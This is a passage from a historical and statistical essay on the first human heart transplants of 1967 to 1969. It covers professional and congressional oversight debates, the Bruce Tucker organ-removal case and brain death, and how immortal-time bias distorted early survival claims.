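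The Board did not ask surgeons to stop. In *Cardiac Transplantation in Man*, it accepted transplants as experiments but said that nobody could yet regard the operation as an accepted treatment, "even as a heroic one". It described sewing in the heart as only the first step in an exploration of the unknown. It then set conditions for anyone who wanted to go ahead:

- The surgical team should have extensive laboratory experience of heart transplantation.
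- The hospital should be able to bring every kind of scientific expertise that the experiment needed, including immunology, to every case.
- The team should write down its overall plan of study before operating.
- The team should arrange to keep making systematic observations for as long as the recipient lived.

At the February meeting, McDermott had also said that surgeons should get the patient's informed consent and operate only on people who would otherwise die.

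The Board set these conditions because no controlled experiment had compared transplants with other treatment, so nobody knew whether they were better. Each operation was justified partly by what doctors could learn from it, and a team that could not study the patient properly would learn little. McDermott told the New York Times that many surgeons had the skill to do the operation and faced a "terrible temptation" to use it. The Board hoped to discourage them, and if hospitals followed its advice, there would be few transplants.

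Almost every major American newspaper covered the statement. A senator put it into the Congressional Record, and the State Department sent it to the main US embassies. But the Board had no power to inspect hospitals, refuse permission for operations or punish surgeons who ignored its advice. Of the 54 heart transplants performed in the United States in 1968, 52 came after the statement. Some of those teams no doubt met its conditions, but Shumway's complaint about inexperienced hospitals suggests that others did not.

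Francis Moore, a prominent surgeon at Harvard, attacked the statement from the other direction. He was shocked that it came from a board with no surgeons and no immunologist with experience of heart transplants. He thought the Board should have consulted the people who had worked on these problems for almost 20 years. McDermott replied that the Board was meant to be a "disinterested group". Both had a point, though Glaser had spoken to the Stanford surgeons, so the Board was better informed and somewhat less disinterested than it would otherwise have been.

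Moore also asked why the Board had singled out the heart when surgeons were transplanting other organs. The main medical reason was that patients with a failed heart had no equivalent of dialysis. De Bakey added that a kidney could lose much of its tissue to rejection and still keep the patient alive, whereas a heart with the same damage might not.

De Bakey's conditions were a little stricter than the Board's. He wanted surgeons to operate only when a transplant was the patient's only chance of survival, and only if the team had extensive experience transplanting hearts in animals and kidneys in people. Barnard had performed one kidney transplant before he operated on Washkansky. De Bakey also warned his colleagues that if doctors did not settle these questions themselves, others would impose restrictions on them.

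The American Medical Association took up the subject in June. In *Ethical Guidelines for Organ Transplantation* (1968), its Judicial Council asked for special training and laboratory experience, adequate hospital facilities, and careful consideration of other treatments first. Doctors were to explain the risks and alternatives, avoid raising expectations too high, and put the patient before their interest in science. They were normally to report to the profession before they talked to the press. Possible donors were to receive the same care as other patients with the same injury, and at least one doctor other than the recipient's had to determine that the donor was dead. The Council offered this as guidance and did not say how much experience was enough, so surgeons could decide for themselves whether they had enough.

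Three years later, one team still relied mainly on its own leader to check that it was following the rules. Its *Protocol for Adult Human Cardiac Transplantation* (1971) let the principal investigator decide whether an operation could go ahead, although he had the most reason to want it. He personally confirmed that the recipient had only days or weeks to live, that there was signed consent for both patients, and, after consulting a neurologist or neurosurgeon, that the donor was dead. The protocol was careful in other ways, and required the team to repeat the test of the donor's brain activity after 24 hours.

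### Senator Mondale's commission

Walter Mondale, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, wanted somebody outside the profession to look at these questions. He proposed a national commission to study the ethical and social implications of new medical research and to advise the president and Congress. It would have covered much more than transplants and had no say over individual operations, but Time reported that some surgeons imagined a commission that approved each transplant and declared each donor dead before the team could begin.

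A Senate subcommittee held hearings on the proposal between 7 March and 2 April 1968. Owen Wangensteen, who had trained Barnard and many of the country's leading surgeons, argued that the commission was unnecessary because researchers with government money already needed a supervisory committee's approval before trying a new operation on patients. He was right about the rule, but it didn't cover surgeons who paid for transplants in some other way.

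Barnard said at first that a foreigner should not advise Congress, and that he would only describe how things worked in South Africa. He argued that his transplant team already amounted to a commission because it included senior doctors from many specialties, but the doctors on it were people who wanted to do the operation.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut asked whether doctors should make all the decisions about very expensive operations when the public was paying for the research. Barnard answered that the public also pays for wars, but generals make the decisions in them. The audience applauded. The comparison was weak, because in the United States generals answer to a civilian president, and Congress decides whether to keep paying for the war.

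Barnard's best-known reply was that a commission would insult American doctors and, within a few years, put them so far behind that they would "never be able to catch up with me". He was appealing to national competition just after saying that he was not competing with his American colleagues. The concern about delay was still serious, because if approval takes months and patients have weeks to live, some will die waiting. But Mondale was proposing a study, which need not have delayed anyone's operation.

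Some of Mondale's sympathizers also had doubts. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1968), who testified twice, approved of the aim but thought the subject was far too big. It took in nearly everything from birth to death, and he doubted that any commission could reach conclusions on so many disputed questions. In January he had suggested that Congress concentrate on the laws needed for organ transplants, which ordinary committee hearings could deal with.

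Heart transplants had helped start the discussion, but Congress did not set up a national commission on human experimentation until the 1970s, after a series of scandals about research on people. It set up a second, with a broader remit, in 1978. Most transplant teams had stopped operating long before the first commission, so Barnard's prediction that a commission would hold American surgeons back was never tested.

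### Bruce Tucker

Most of the argument was about the recipients, but Nadas was one of the few who began with the donors. He had no evidence that anyone had mistreated them, but he could imagine "vultures waiting for these people to die". He also asked what would happen when a patient was difficult to look after and the money for his care was running out.

Bruce Tucker, a 54-year-old black man, fell and fractured his skull in Richmond, Virginia, on 24 May 1968. He arrived alone by ambulance at the Medical College of Virginia, where Lower worked, a little after six in the evening. Compton, the judge who later heard the case, set out what happened next almost minute by minute.

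Neurosurgeons operated on Tucker from eleven that night until about two in the morning. Lower had a patient waiting for a heart, a white man called Joseph Klett. Shortly after midnight, during Tucker's operation, Lower read Tucker's chart, considering him as a possible donor. Tucker was in slightly better condition after the operation than before. At half past eleven that morning, his doctors put him on a ventilator, and fifteen minutes later one of them wrote that he had no chance of recovery. Early in the afternoon, a neurologist recorded his brain activity once, found none, and concluded that he was dead from a neurological point of view. His heart was still beating, and his temperature and blood pressure were normal for someone in his condition.

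Tucker's doctor switched off the ventilator at about 3.30 and pronounced him dead at 3.35, two minutes after Lower had made the first cut in Klett's chest. Another surgeon took out Tucker's heart at 4.32. Klett died of rejection within a week.

Nobody in Tucker's family knew about any of this. The medical examiner, whose permission the surgeons needed, told them to look for relatives first. The police went to Tucker's address and found no one. Meanwhile a close friend of his was asking for him at three of the hospital's information desks, and none could help her. His brother William was at work within 15 blocks of the hospital. William's business card, with his telephone number, was in Tucker's wallet.

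The medical examiner gave permission under a law about unclaimed bodies. VCU's *The Case of Bruce Tucker and the First Heart Transplant in Virginia*, an account by the university that now includes the medical college, notes that this law required a 24-hour search for relatives. The surgeons removed Tucker's heart within an hour after he was pronounced dead. When William arrived that evening, the staff told him that his brother was dead but not that they had taken his organs; the family learned that from the undertaker.

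William Tucker, represented by future Virginia governor L. Douglas Wilder, sued the surgeons and the medical examiner for wrongful death. The trial began in May 1972, and the first issue was whether his brother Bruce had been alive when the surgeons took his heart. Tucker's side presented enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Bruce would have lived for at least another day if the doctors had left the ventilator on. That would matter only if the law counted him as alive while he was on the ventilator, so the definition of death became central.

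The surgeons asked Compton to accept that a person is dead when the brain is dead. Halfway through the trial, he refused and kept to the older definition, based on circulation and breathing. He thought a special rule for transplants would cause chaos elsewhere, raising questions such as whether a life insurance company would have to pay out while the customer's heart was still beating, or whether the customer's wife could remarry without committing bigamy. He thought only the legislature should make such a change, as Kansas's legislature had in 1970.

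An international conference on organ transplantation was taking place in Richmond during the trial, and some of the doctors attending it testified. Richmond Free Press' *New book revisits shameful transplant practice* quotes a description of the jury as "swamped by a series of experts" for the defence. By the end of the trial, Compton had changed his mind, and he told the jurors that they could consider brain death as well as the traditional definition. The jury, seven white men, found for the surgeons. Virginia still had no law that recognized brain death. By 1975, Kansas, Maryland and California did, according to Converse's law review article on the case, *But When Did He Die?*

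Compton gave a murder trial as one example of the chaos that might follow, and Texas already had such a case. Two teenagers in Houston faced charges of beating Clarence Nicks to death in April 1968, and his heart had gone to a transplant patient. Nobody disputed that he died of severe brain damage, but NZPA-Reuter's *Heart Donor's Death Raises Legal Problem* reported that doctors disagreed about when he died. If Nicks had legally been alive when the surgeons removed his heart, a defence lawyer could argue that the surgeons had killed him.

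In the middle of 1968, many surgeons were still shocked when Barnard said he would remove a beating heart from a donor whose brain was certainly dead. Two months later, most of those at the Manhattan meeting accepted brain death, and Cooley agreed completely. Only Hardy urged caution, saying that parts of the public might need time to be persuaded that it was moral.

In Malta, Barnard defended the use of donors by comparing it with ordinary hospital practice. When a patient dies in hospital at night, he said, the most junior doctor certifies the death and nobody questions it. If there is permission for a post-mortem, a pathologist may then remove the heart and keep it in a jar to show to students. Barnard asked why anyone should object when a team of senior doctors, taking far more care, puts the heart into a patient who needs it. For him, the moral question was whether it was right to bury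 a heart that could have helped somebody.

This is a good answer to people who thought doctors could not tell when a donor was dead. It does not address the lack of consent from Tucker's family, because Barnard's pathologist has permission. Compton had asked the jury to consider whether the doctors took proper care in looking for relatives, and its verdict cleared them. But the family's objection would still apply even if Tucker was dead by any definition, because, according to a historical marker that VCU Health quotes, his heart and kidneys were removed "without the consent or knowledge of Tucker's family".

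### What the two sides disagreed about

Some of this dispute was about values. No number of operations could show whether a person with a dead brain and a beating heart is dead, or who has the right to give that heart away. But the two sides also made different factual assumptions.

Gross and Austen thought the results in dogs were already a warning, while De Bakey thought people might do better than animals. Their disagreement raises the question of whether surgeons could have foreseen that most of their patients would die within months, and whether more laboratory work or better-prepared teams would have saved some of them. Barnard believed his patients had lived longer than they would have with their old hearts, while the Board on Medicine said nobody knew whether recipients did.

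The last disagreement was about control. Barnard and Lillehei trusted surgeons to judge when to operate, which assumes that surgeons would stop if the operation was doing more harm than good. Most of them did stop, without a commission or an enforceable rule. How far anyone should have trusted them depends heavily on whether they stopped because of the deaths or because they ran out of donors, money or willing patients.

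## Whether the deaths could have been foreseen and better preparation would have helped

By December 1967, Shumway and Lower had been transplanting hearts in dogs for eight years. If the dogs died of the same causes as the patients of 1968, and about as often, surgeons had fair warning before the rush began.

### What happened to the dogs

In December 1959, at Stanford, Shumway and Lower first showed that a dog could recover completely from heart transplant surgery. The dogs received no drugs against rejection and lived for 4 to 21 days. They behaved almost normally until rejection killed them, which was good evidence that a heart can work after its nerves are cut.

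Once azathioprine and steroids were available, the researchers gave a dog high doses whenever its electrocardiogram pointed to rejection, then lowered them again to limit infection and poisoning by the drugs. A few dogs lived for more than a year. Lower and colleagues recall that these few did a lot to encourage surgeons to try the operation on people, but they also list three results that dampened their enthusiasm:

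- In about 25% to 30% of acute rejection crises, the drugs controlled the rejection with difficulty or not at all.
- Dogs that needed high doses, or needed the drugs continuously, often got infections.
- Every dog that lived for more than three months had some narrowing of the coronary arteries. In some of the longest survivors, a few of these arteries were almost blocked.

Lower presented these findings in 1967, before anyone had transplanted a human heart into a patient. Acute rejection, infection and chronic rejection then became the main causes of death in people. The failure rate was also about the same, since doctors could reverse only about 70% of rejection crises in patients.

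That rate is worse than it sounds, because a patient can have several crises. At Stanford, doctors reversed 19 crises in nine patients, or about two each. If a patient has a 70% chance of surviving each crisis, regardless of earlier ones, the chance of surviving two is 49% and of surviving three is 34%. The transplant registry estimated that 52% of patients were alive after four weeks and 31% after three months. The close agreement is partly luck, because some patients survived crises that doctors failed to reverse, and others died of other causes. Still, anyone who had done this calculation in 1967 would have expected many early deaths.

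The warning about the coronary arteries doesn't seem to have reached many people. In *La transplantation cardiaque*, the proceedings of the Montreal conference of June 1969, Morin calls coronary disease in the transplanted hearts unexpected. *Christiaan Barnard* describes the chronic rejection that killed Blaiberg as "hitherto unknown". It was new in people, but Lower had seen it in dogs and told his colleagues.

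Lower knew all this and still operated on four patients. He had hoped better tissue matching and antilymphocyte globulin would make rejection less of a problem in people than in dogs. Afterwards, he and his colleagues wrote that mortality had been "significantly higher than was anticipated". He told the Montreal conference that the post-mortem on his first patient had "dispelled any illusions we may have harbored" about the human heart being especially resistant.

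### Why surgeons expected people to do better

The National Heart Institute, the US government's centre for heart research, held the O'Hare conference a week after Washkansky's death. The surgeons there disagreed widely about whether animal research and experience with human kidney and liver transplants were enough to justify operating. De Bakey set out his impressions in a letter two days later.

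He argued in the letter, as he did in print a month later, that people with new hearts might do better than animals because people with new kidneys had. He also wrote that nobody knew how well the drugs would work for human hearts.

This argument was reasonable, but it relied on the single precedent of kidney transplants, which was favourable because patients could survive a failed graft. De Bakey pointed out in the same letter that heart patients could not. Even if the drugs worked equally well in both groups, more of the heart patients would die.

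The participants at O'Hare wanted more money for research on rejection, animal work and some trials in patients. They estimated the cost at about 20,000 dollars a patient and suggested giving each centre 150,000 dollars for the following year, enough for seven patients. They wanted the money to go to centres with experience of both heart surgery and transplantation. De Bakey expected fewer than six patients at each centre.

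De Bakey's estimate was about right for most hospitals. Some 50 teams performed roughly 150 transplants in 1968 and 1969, an average of about three each. But the estimate did not cover how many hospitals would start, and a few teams, probably including his own, far exceeded it. By the summer of 1969, 26 heart recipients had died in Houston. Cooley had reported 16 deaths, so De Bakey's group had presumably lost about ten patients in less than a year.

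### What surgeons learned from patients

The dogs had been healthy until the day of the operation, while the patients had been ill for months or years. Surgeons at the University of Michigan found that this affected how much blood a patient needed. A body with a failing heart retains extra fluid, and after their three transplants the heart-lung machine still held 2, 3.5 and 5 litres of the patients' own blood. Returning it all could have overloaded the new heart.

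Surgeons learned other lessons from patients' deaths. Ross's first patient in London died when blood clots reached his lungs. The clots had formed in a small pouch of his old right atrium that the surgeons had left in place, and Ross then recommended cutting out these pouches. Lower's third patient had antibodies against his donor's tissue before the operation, but the standard test, which used white blood cells, missed them. A test with the donor's kidney cells found them only after the patient had died of a rejection that began on the fourth day and that no dose of drugs could stop.

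The most important lesson was that heart patients needed stronger immunosuppression than kidney patients in the first weeks. Immunologists working with De Bakey compared immune responses by injecting people waiting for transplants with a sea snail protein, which their immune systems would not have met before. All the heart patients they tested made antibodies against it within two weeks, and none of the kidney patients did. In a skin test, six of 15 heart patients reacted more strongly than any of the five kidney patients.

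Surgeons might have worked this out earlier. The immunologists said the result was not surprising, and cited a 1965 paper by Wilson, Kirkpatrick and Talmage on how kidney failure suppresses the immune system. Someone who knew that paper could have guessed that doses based on kidney patients would be too low for heart patients with healthy kidneys. Ross gave his first patient small doses and no antilymphocyte globulin, and the patient had a severe rejection after six days.

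Sometimes a team did not apply what it had learned in its own laboratory. The Michigan surgeons knew from experiments on dogs and calves that a transplanted heart needs isoproterenol, a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder, but they did not give it to their first patient preventively. Two hours after the operation his heart nearly stopped, and they had to reopen his chest in a room that was not sterile. He caught a serious infection and spent three months in hospital, but survived. The next two patients received the drug from the start and had no such trouble.

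Nobody had a reliable way to tell how much immunosuppression a patient needed. Doctors in Toronto treated one man aggressively for rejection, and after seven months he died of pneumonia caused by a virus and a fungus. The post-mortem found only slight rejection. Another Toronto patient showed no laboratory signs of rejection and received modest doses, but he died suddenly after seven weeks, and the post-mortem found severe rejection. Better preparation could not have solved this problem without a better test.

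### Results by centre

At the Montreal conference, 11 groups reported on 69 patients who had received human hearts. The table shows the situation in early June 1969. Some of the printed papers give later figures, so the times for Paris, and for Blaiberg in Cape Town, are counted from the dates of the operations.

| Team | Operations | Patients | Alive in June 1969 | Time since surgery, living patients | Survival of those who died |
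|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (Cooley) | from May 1968 | 19 | 3 | over 6 months, almost 3 months, 3 days | 14 hours to almost 9 months |
| Stanford | from January 1968 | 14 | 6 | 9½, 8, 7, 3½ and 2 months, 2 weeks | up to at least 4½ months |
| Montreal Heart Institute | May to November 1968 | 9 | 0 | – | 42 hours to 156 days |
| Cape Town | December 1967 to April 1969 | 5 | 4 | 17, 9, 2 and 1½ months | 18 days |
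| Toronto (three hospitals) | up to May 1969 | 5 | 1 | not given | 1 week to 7 months |
| Richmond | May to October 1968 | 4 | 1 | over 9 months | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Michigan | September 1968 to March 1969 | 3 | 3 | about 9, 6 and 3 months | – |
| Paris (Dubost) | May to November 1968 | 3 | 2 | about 13 and 6 months | 20 hours |
| São Paulo | May 1968 to January 1969 | 3 | 1 | 9 months | 28 and 83 days |
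| London (Ross) | May 1968 to May 1969 | 3 | 1 | 3 weeks | 2 days and 6 weeks |
| Jackson (Hardy) | January 1969 | 1 | 0 | – | 7 days |

Cooley counted 20 transplants in 19 patients, fewer than the 22 that Glyantsev and colleagues credit him with by the end of 1968.

Overall, 22 of the 69 patients (32%) were alive. This measure favors teams that had operated recently. Half of Stanford's survivors had received their hearts less than four months earlier, and one of Cooley's only three days earlier. A fairer measure is six-month survival among patients whose surgery was at least six months earlier. At least three of at most 11 such patients had lived that long at Stanford, at least three of at most 17 in Cooley's group, two of three in Cape Town, and none of nine at the Montreal Heart Institute.

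If laboratory work on hearts had made a large difference, the teams that had done the most of it should have had clearly better survival. Stanford, Richmond and Jackson had all transplanted hearts in large numbers of dogs, and so had Kantrowitz in Brooklyn, whose two patients died within hours. Of these four teams' 21 patients, seven were alive (33%), compared with 15 of the 50 patients (30%) treated by the other eight groups in the table.

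This test is crude because the other eight groups were not all beginners. The Michigan surgeons had also worked on animals, and Zerbini's hospital in São Paulo reported on 40 kidney transplants. The table also leaves out about half the world's patients. By late August 1969, 29 of 141 recipients were alive. Unless many of the 22 survivors in the table had died over the summer, the remaining teams had a little more than one survivor for every ten patients. Many of those teams had operated only once or twice, so inexperience may have contributed to the deaths. But teams with good results may also have been more eager to present them.

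### The puzzle of Cape Town

Barnard had done far less animal work than Shumway, and had used his dogs mainly to practise the surgery. Yet four of his five patients were alive in June 1969, compared with six of Shumway's 14. Barnard's fifth patient, who had received her new heart six weeks before the conference, lived for almost 13 years, and his sixth for more than 23.

Chance could explain much of the early difference. If patients at both hospitals had the same chance of being alive that June, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in ten. The figure for the gap between Stanford and Cooley's group is about one in eight. All three of Michigan's patients survived, but a team whose patients each have a one-in-three chance of surviving will keep all three alive one time in 27. With dozens of teams operating, at least one was likely to have good results by chance.

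Barnard does not seem to have chosen patients with stronger hearts than Stanford did. A healthy adult's heart at rest usually pumps between 2.5 and 4 litres a minute for each square metre of body surface. Barnard's five patients averaged 1.7 before surgery, and the Stanford patients whose output was measured averaged 1.8. Damage to other organs may have mattered more. Ten of the 14 Stanford patients had liver trouble and seven had kidney trouble, but Barnard's report gives no comparable count.

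Surgeons came to think that patient selection mattered. Barnard told the conference that a year earlier they had agreed to take "all comers", whatever their age or disease. Given the poor results, he now wanted an age limit, and he noted that none of the Michigan patients was over 50. It was harder to judge whether the type of heart disease mattered. Cooley suspected that patients with heart muscle disease were bad candidates, because two of his three deaths from acute rejection were in such patients. But all three Michigan patients had heart muscle disease and were alive.

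Timing may also have helped Barnard. After Blaiberg's operation in January 1968, he waited about eight months before the next one. In the meantime, other teams performed dozens of transplants, and 13 of those teams came to his conference in July to compare results. All ten of the 1968 patients who lived for two years had their surgery after 23 August. Stanford's survivors, Lower's one survivor and all the Michigan patients also had their surgery in late August or later. Surgeons who operated later could learn from other teams' mistakes, and this may have helped them more than operating on more dogs would have.

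Barnard's unit was also well prepared by its experience with open-heart surgery, which a count of dogs leaves out. According to *Christiaan Barnard*, the unit's results were excellent, and perhaps the best in the world for one complicated heart defect present from birth. Such a unit would be good at caring for very sick patients in the days after an operation.

But good surgery was not enough to keep patients alive. At the Montreal Heart Institute, the first patient received a damaged donor heart and died after 42 hours. The team changed how it cooled donor hearts, and the next eight all worked well from the start. One patient's new heart kept his blood pressure steady through a five-hour operation on his main abdominal artery the day after his transplant. All eight patients still died within 156 days, mostly from rejection or infection.

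Of the 26 deaths in Houston, 13 were from rejection, eight from infection and five from other causes. A better-prepared team could have prevented some of those last five with better surgery and aftercare. More careful dosing of anti-rejection drugs might have saved some of the other 21 patients, but doctors had no drug that reliably stopped rejection without exposing the patient to infection.

### What it would take to find out

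To separate preparation from luck, a researcher would need the same facts about every patient at every hospital: age, type of heart disease, the state of the liver and kidneys, tissue match, drug doses, date of surgery, and cause of death. The researcher would also need to know how many animals each team had kept alive, for how long, and how many kidney transplants the team had done. The researcher could then compare similar patients who had surgery at about the same time.

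The international registry did not collect most of this. Its organisers decided in January 1969 to keep reporting simple, and left out drug treatment, methods of preserving the heart and the details of tissue matching. Anyone with a more specific question would have to ask the teams for their own records. Morin thought those records had yielded rather little, given that surgeons had operated on more than 130 people. The Board on Medicine had asked in February 1968 for a plan of study written in advance, but teams had rarely written one, and they had rarely stopped to reassess their results.

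Even complete records might not have shown whether better preparation helped. Suppose good preparation raised survival from 30% to 50%, which would be a very large benefit. A study would need about 90 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. By the end of 1971, surgeons had performed only 184 heart transplants worldwide.

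## Whether the early transplants lengthened life

In August 1969, the week after Blaiberg died, Barnard defended heart transplants with a calculation. His five patients had survived for a total of 1,101 days, an average of 220 each, according to Time. Other patients in Cape Town and at Stanford had qualified for a transplant but died because no donor turned up, and they had survived for an average of 30 days. "So," said Barnard, "we have an improvement of about 600%."

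The arithmetic is right, but Blaiberg's 594 days make up more than half of the total, and the other four patients averaged about 127 days. The total was also provisional, because some of the patients were still alive. The fifth had lived with her new heart for only about four months, but she went on to survive almost 13 years in all, which would raise the average for the five to more than 1,000 days. An average that depends so heavily on one patient is a poor guide to what a typical patient could expect.

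Stanford had made the same comparison in June, with more patients. Six of its 14 recipients were alive, while 11 other candidates had died after waiting a month on average. Shumway's team concluded in *La transplantation cardiaque* that a successful transplant could bring "significant prolongation of useful life". The worldwide figures also looked encouraging. Lower and colleagues reported that 20 of the first 100 patients whose surgery was more than six months in the past were alive. By comparison, none of the 11 Stanford candidates who died waiting had lived three months after joining the list.

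The comparison group was flawed because it included only patients who died before a donor was found. Candidates who lived longer usually received a heart, and their survival then counted in favour of transplantation.

### How a useless operation can look good

Immortal-time bias is the error of crediting a treatment with the time patients had to survive to receive it. The waiting time is called "immortal" because nobody in the transplant group could have died during it. *Immortal Time-Bias–Corrected Survival of Highly Sensitized Patients and HLA-desensitized Kidney Transplant Recipients* explains that a patient who died before surgery would have counted as a death on the waiting list.

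A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that:

- Accepted patients die at a constant rate, and would live for 30 days on average without surgery.
- Donors arrive at a constant rate, so that a patient who stayed alive would wait 20 days on average.
- The operation has no effect at all on how long anyone lives.

Each day, a waiting patient has about a 1 in 30 chance of dying and a 1 in 20 chance of getting a heart. The chance that the wait ends that day is therefore 1/30 + 1/20 = 1/12, and the average wait is 12 days. Because these chances stay the same from day to day, a short wait is as likely to end in death as a long one. Patients who die waiting and patients who receive a heart therefore both wait an average of 12 days.

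The death rate of 1/30 is 40% of the combined rate of 1/12, so out of 100 candidates, 40 die waiting and 60 receive a heart. Because the death rate is constant, someone who has survived for 12 days is no closer to death than on the first day. The 60 recipients therefore live an average of 30 days after their useless operation, or 42 days from acceptance. The total is 40 × 12 + 60 × 42 = 3,000 days, or 30 days per candidate, the same average as if nobody had operated.

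A surgeon who compared 42 days with 12 would report an improvement of 250%. Barnard was more careful and counted only the days after surgery. In the example, that still gives 30 days against 12, an improvement of 150%, because the comparison group consists entirely of people who died early. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* makes the general point that leaving the immortal time out of the count does not fully remove the bias.

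The same error occurs outside medicine. A 2001 article reported that actors who had won an Oscar lived almost four years longer than less successful actors, but it counted the years before they won as years lived as winners. In *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?*, Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley corrected the error, and the advantage fell to about one year, which could easily have been due to chance.

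The bias probably explains part of the 600% but not all of it. In theory, an operation with no effect could have produced Barnard's figures. If candidates would have lived for 220 days on average without surgery, and donors turned up after 35 days on average, those who died waiting would have lasted an average of 30 days and recipients would have lived an average of 220 days after surgery. But only about 14% of candidates would have died waiting. At Stanford, 11 died waiting and 14 received hearts, so the real candidates were much sicker than in this example.

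### The argument over the Stanford data

After 1968, two American programmes, Cooley's in Houston and Shumway's at Stanford, had enough patients for a serious analysis. In *Nonparametric Tests of Independence for Censored Data*, Brown, Hollander and Korwar (1973) recount the debate. In 1969, Messmer and three colleagues in Houston, including Cooley, concluded that their recipients had lived longer than they otherwise would have, but that the extra time was not worth the suffering and other burdens. In 1971, Clark and colleagues at Stanford also concluded that transplants extended life, and their programme continued.

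Both groups had compared recipients with candidates who died before a donor was found. In a 1972 reassessment, Mitchell Gail pointed out that this method was badly biased. Statisticians had warned against this kind of error since the nineteenth century, so the surgeons could have avoided it.

The simplest correction is to count everybody's time on the waiting list. By June 1969, the 11 Stanford candidates who died waiting had spent a total of about 330 days on the list. The 14 recipients had spent roughly another 280 days on it before their operations, judging by the dates Brown and colleagues give. That makes one death for about every 55 days of waiting. If the death rate was constant, a candidate without a transplant could expect to live for 55 days, not 30.

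The death rate was probably not constant, though. Some candidates were much sicker than others, and once the sickest had died, the rest had better prospects. Stanford took a few candidates off its list because they had improved. One man, accepted on 1 May 1969 at age 30, never had a transplant and was still alive 1,400 days later, on 1 March 1973. He was probably one of three patients whom Stanford's June 1969 comparison left out because they were still waiting. If we include his 1,400 days with the survival times of the 11 patients who died, the average survival without a transplant rises from one month to nearly five.

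Brown and colleagues found another sign of this in the recipients. Those who had waited longer for a heart tended to live longer after the transplant, and the pattern was unlikely to be due to chance. They suggested that this was probably because only the hardier patients survived a long wait.

Turnbull, Brown and Hu took Gail's criticism into account in an analysis published in 1974. It covered 82 candidates up to March 1973, of whom 52 had received a heart. They compared survival after a transplant with survival without one, which included the time recipients had spent waiting for a heart. The two were quite consistent, so the analysis showed no clear benefit. The three statisticians said that nobody could settle the question, because too few candidates had lived for long without a transplant to show how the recipients would have fared without one. There was good evidence that the operation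 did not shorten life by much on average, and some survivors lived far better than before.

### Treating a transplant as a change of status

The best way to remove the bias is to move patients from one group to the other when they receive a transplant. One Stanford recipient waited 50 days for a heart and lived for 624 days with it, so he should count as a patient without a transplant for the first 50 days and as a patient with one after that. In R Documentation's *heart*, a version of the Stanford data for the statistics program R, each row gives the start and end of an interval and whether the patient died at the end of it, so recipients can have separate rows for the time before and after surgery.

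In the made-up example, this calculation correctly shows that the operation had no effect. The 100 candidates spend a total of 1,200 days waiting, and 40 of them die in that time, which is one death every 30 days. The 60 recipients live for a total of 1,800 days after surgery and all of them die, which is also one death every 30 days.

Real patients do not die at a constant rate, so the comparison also has to account for how long each patient has survived since acceptance. Nathan Mantel and David Byar showed how to do this with the Stanford patients in *Evaluation of Response-Time Data Involving Transient States* (1974). When a candidate dies, say on the 40th day after acceptance, the statistician looks at everyone who lived to their own 40th day. If a third of them had a new heart by then, and the operation does nothing, recipients should account for a third of the deaths on that day. The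 statistician adds up these shares over all the deaths to get the expected number of deaths among recipients, then compares it with the actual number.

In *Covariance analysis of heart transplant survival data* (1977), Crowley and Hu used updated records, which had grown to cover 103 patients. They allowed for several other differences between patients at the same time, including how well the donor's tissue matched.

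In a model of this type, adjusted for age, year of acceptance and earlier heart surgery, a recipient's estimated risk of dying at the start of the programme was 54% of what it would have been without a transplant. But this estimate is very uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from 19%, a very large benefit, to 152%, which would mean that the operation did harm. The estimated benefit also shrinks to almost nothing for candidates accepted three years later, because candidates without a new heart were doing better by then. In 1983, Aitkin, Laird and Francis published another analysis, *A reanalysis of the Stanford heart transplant data*.

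This method has a weakness too, because it assumes that patients who received a heart on a given day were otherwise like those who went on waiting. That is plausible if the next heart went to whoever had the right blood group, but less so if surgeons passed over patients who looked too ill for the operation or seemed to be improving.

Meanwhile, Stanford's recipients were living longer. *Cardiac transplantation in man. Review of first three years' experience* (Clark, Schroeder and colleagues, 1973) estimated one-year survival at 37% for the first 29. *Does cardiac transplantation prolong life and improve its quality?* (Hunt, Rider and colleagues, 1976) put it at 52% for all 109 recipients up to August 1976. It also gave a figure of 80% for the 69 patients who had lived for more than three months, but that group excludes everyone the operation killed early. Even the 52% survival rate does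 not by itself show that transplants lengthened life, because surgeons may have begun choosing patients who would have lived longer anyway.

### What surgeons could know in 1969

By the summer of 1969, it was clear that a few people could live well for more than a year with someone else's heart. To know whether the operation lengthened life on average, surgeons had to know how long such patients lived without it. The table compares the transplant registry's worldwide survival estimates from that June with two guesses for candidates who never got a heart. The first guess uses Barnard's average of 30 days, the second uses the 55 days from Stanford's waiting list, and both assume a constant death rate.

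| Time | Recipients alive | Alive without a transplant, if the average is 30 days | Alive without a transplant, if the average is 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 85% | 97% | 98% |
| 1 week | 58% | 79% | 88% |
| 4 weeks | 52% | 39% | 60% |
| 3 months | 31% | 5% | 19% |
| 6 months | 15% | under 1% | 4% |

On either guess, many recipients who died in the first week would probably have lived for a few more weeks with their old hearts, while a minority lived for many months longer than they otherwise would have. With the 55-day figure, recipients lived for an average of about 60 days in the first six months, and candidates without a transplant for about 53, so the gains and losses over that period nearly cancel out. Most of the benefit would have to come from the few recipients who lived longer than six months.

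The case for a benefit therefore depends on the bottom row. If 15% of candidates would have lived for six months without a transplant, instead of 4%, the recipients' advantage at that point disappears. Almost nobody had been on a waiting list for that long, because nearly all candidates died or received a heart sooner. Having more patients would not have improved the estimate much as long as surgeons transplanted nearly everyone who survived the wait.

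A surgeon in 1969 could have told a candidate that about two in five recipients died within a week and that between one in seven and one in five lived more than six months. But he could not honestly have said how the candidate's chances would compare without a transplant. Barnard's claim that his patients had gained time was plausible, especially for those closest to death, but his 600% figure did not measure how much time they had gained.

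Barnard's case rested on patients' opinions as well as the number of days they lived. He told the Montreal conference that patients were best qualified to judge the operation. He had asked Blaiberg when it had become worthwhile, and Blaiberg said thirty minutes after surgery, because he could breathe without struggling. At Stanford, the four patients who had lived for more than three months could exercise hard enough to raise their oxygen use to between four and six times its resting level. For someone who could hardly breathe, these benefits might have been worth a shorter life. But only survivors could provide this evidence. Messmer's group thought recipients had gained time that was not worth what they went through, so even surgeons who agreed that the operation lengthened life could disagree about whether to offer it.

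### Whether surgeons could have run a randomized trial

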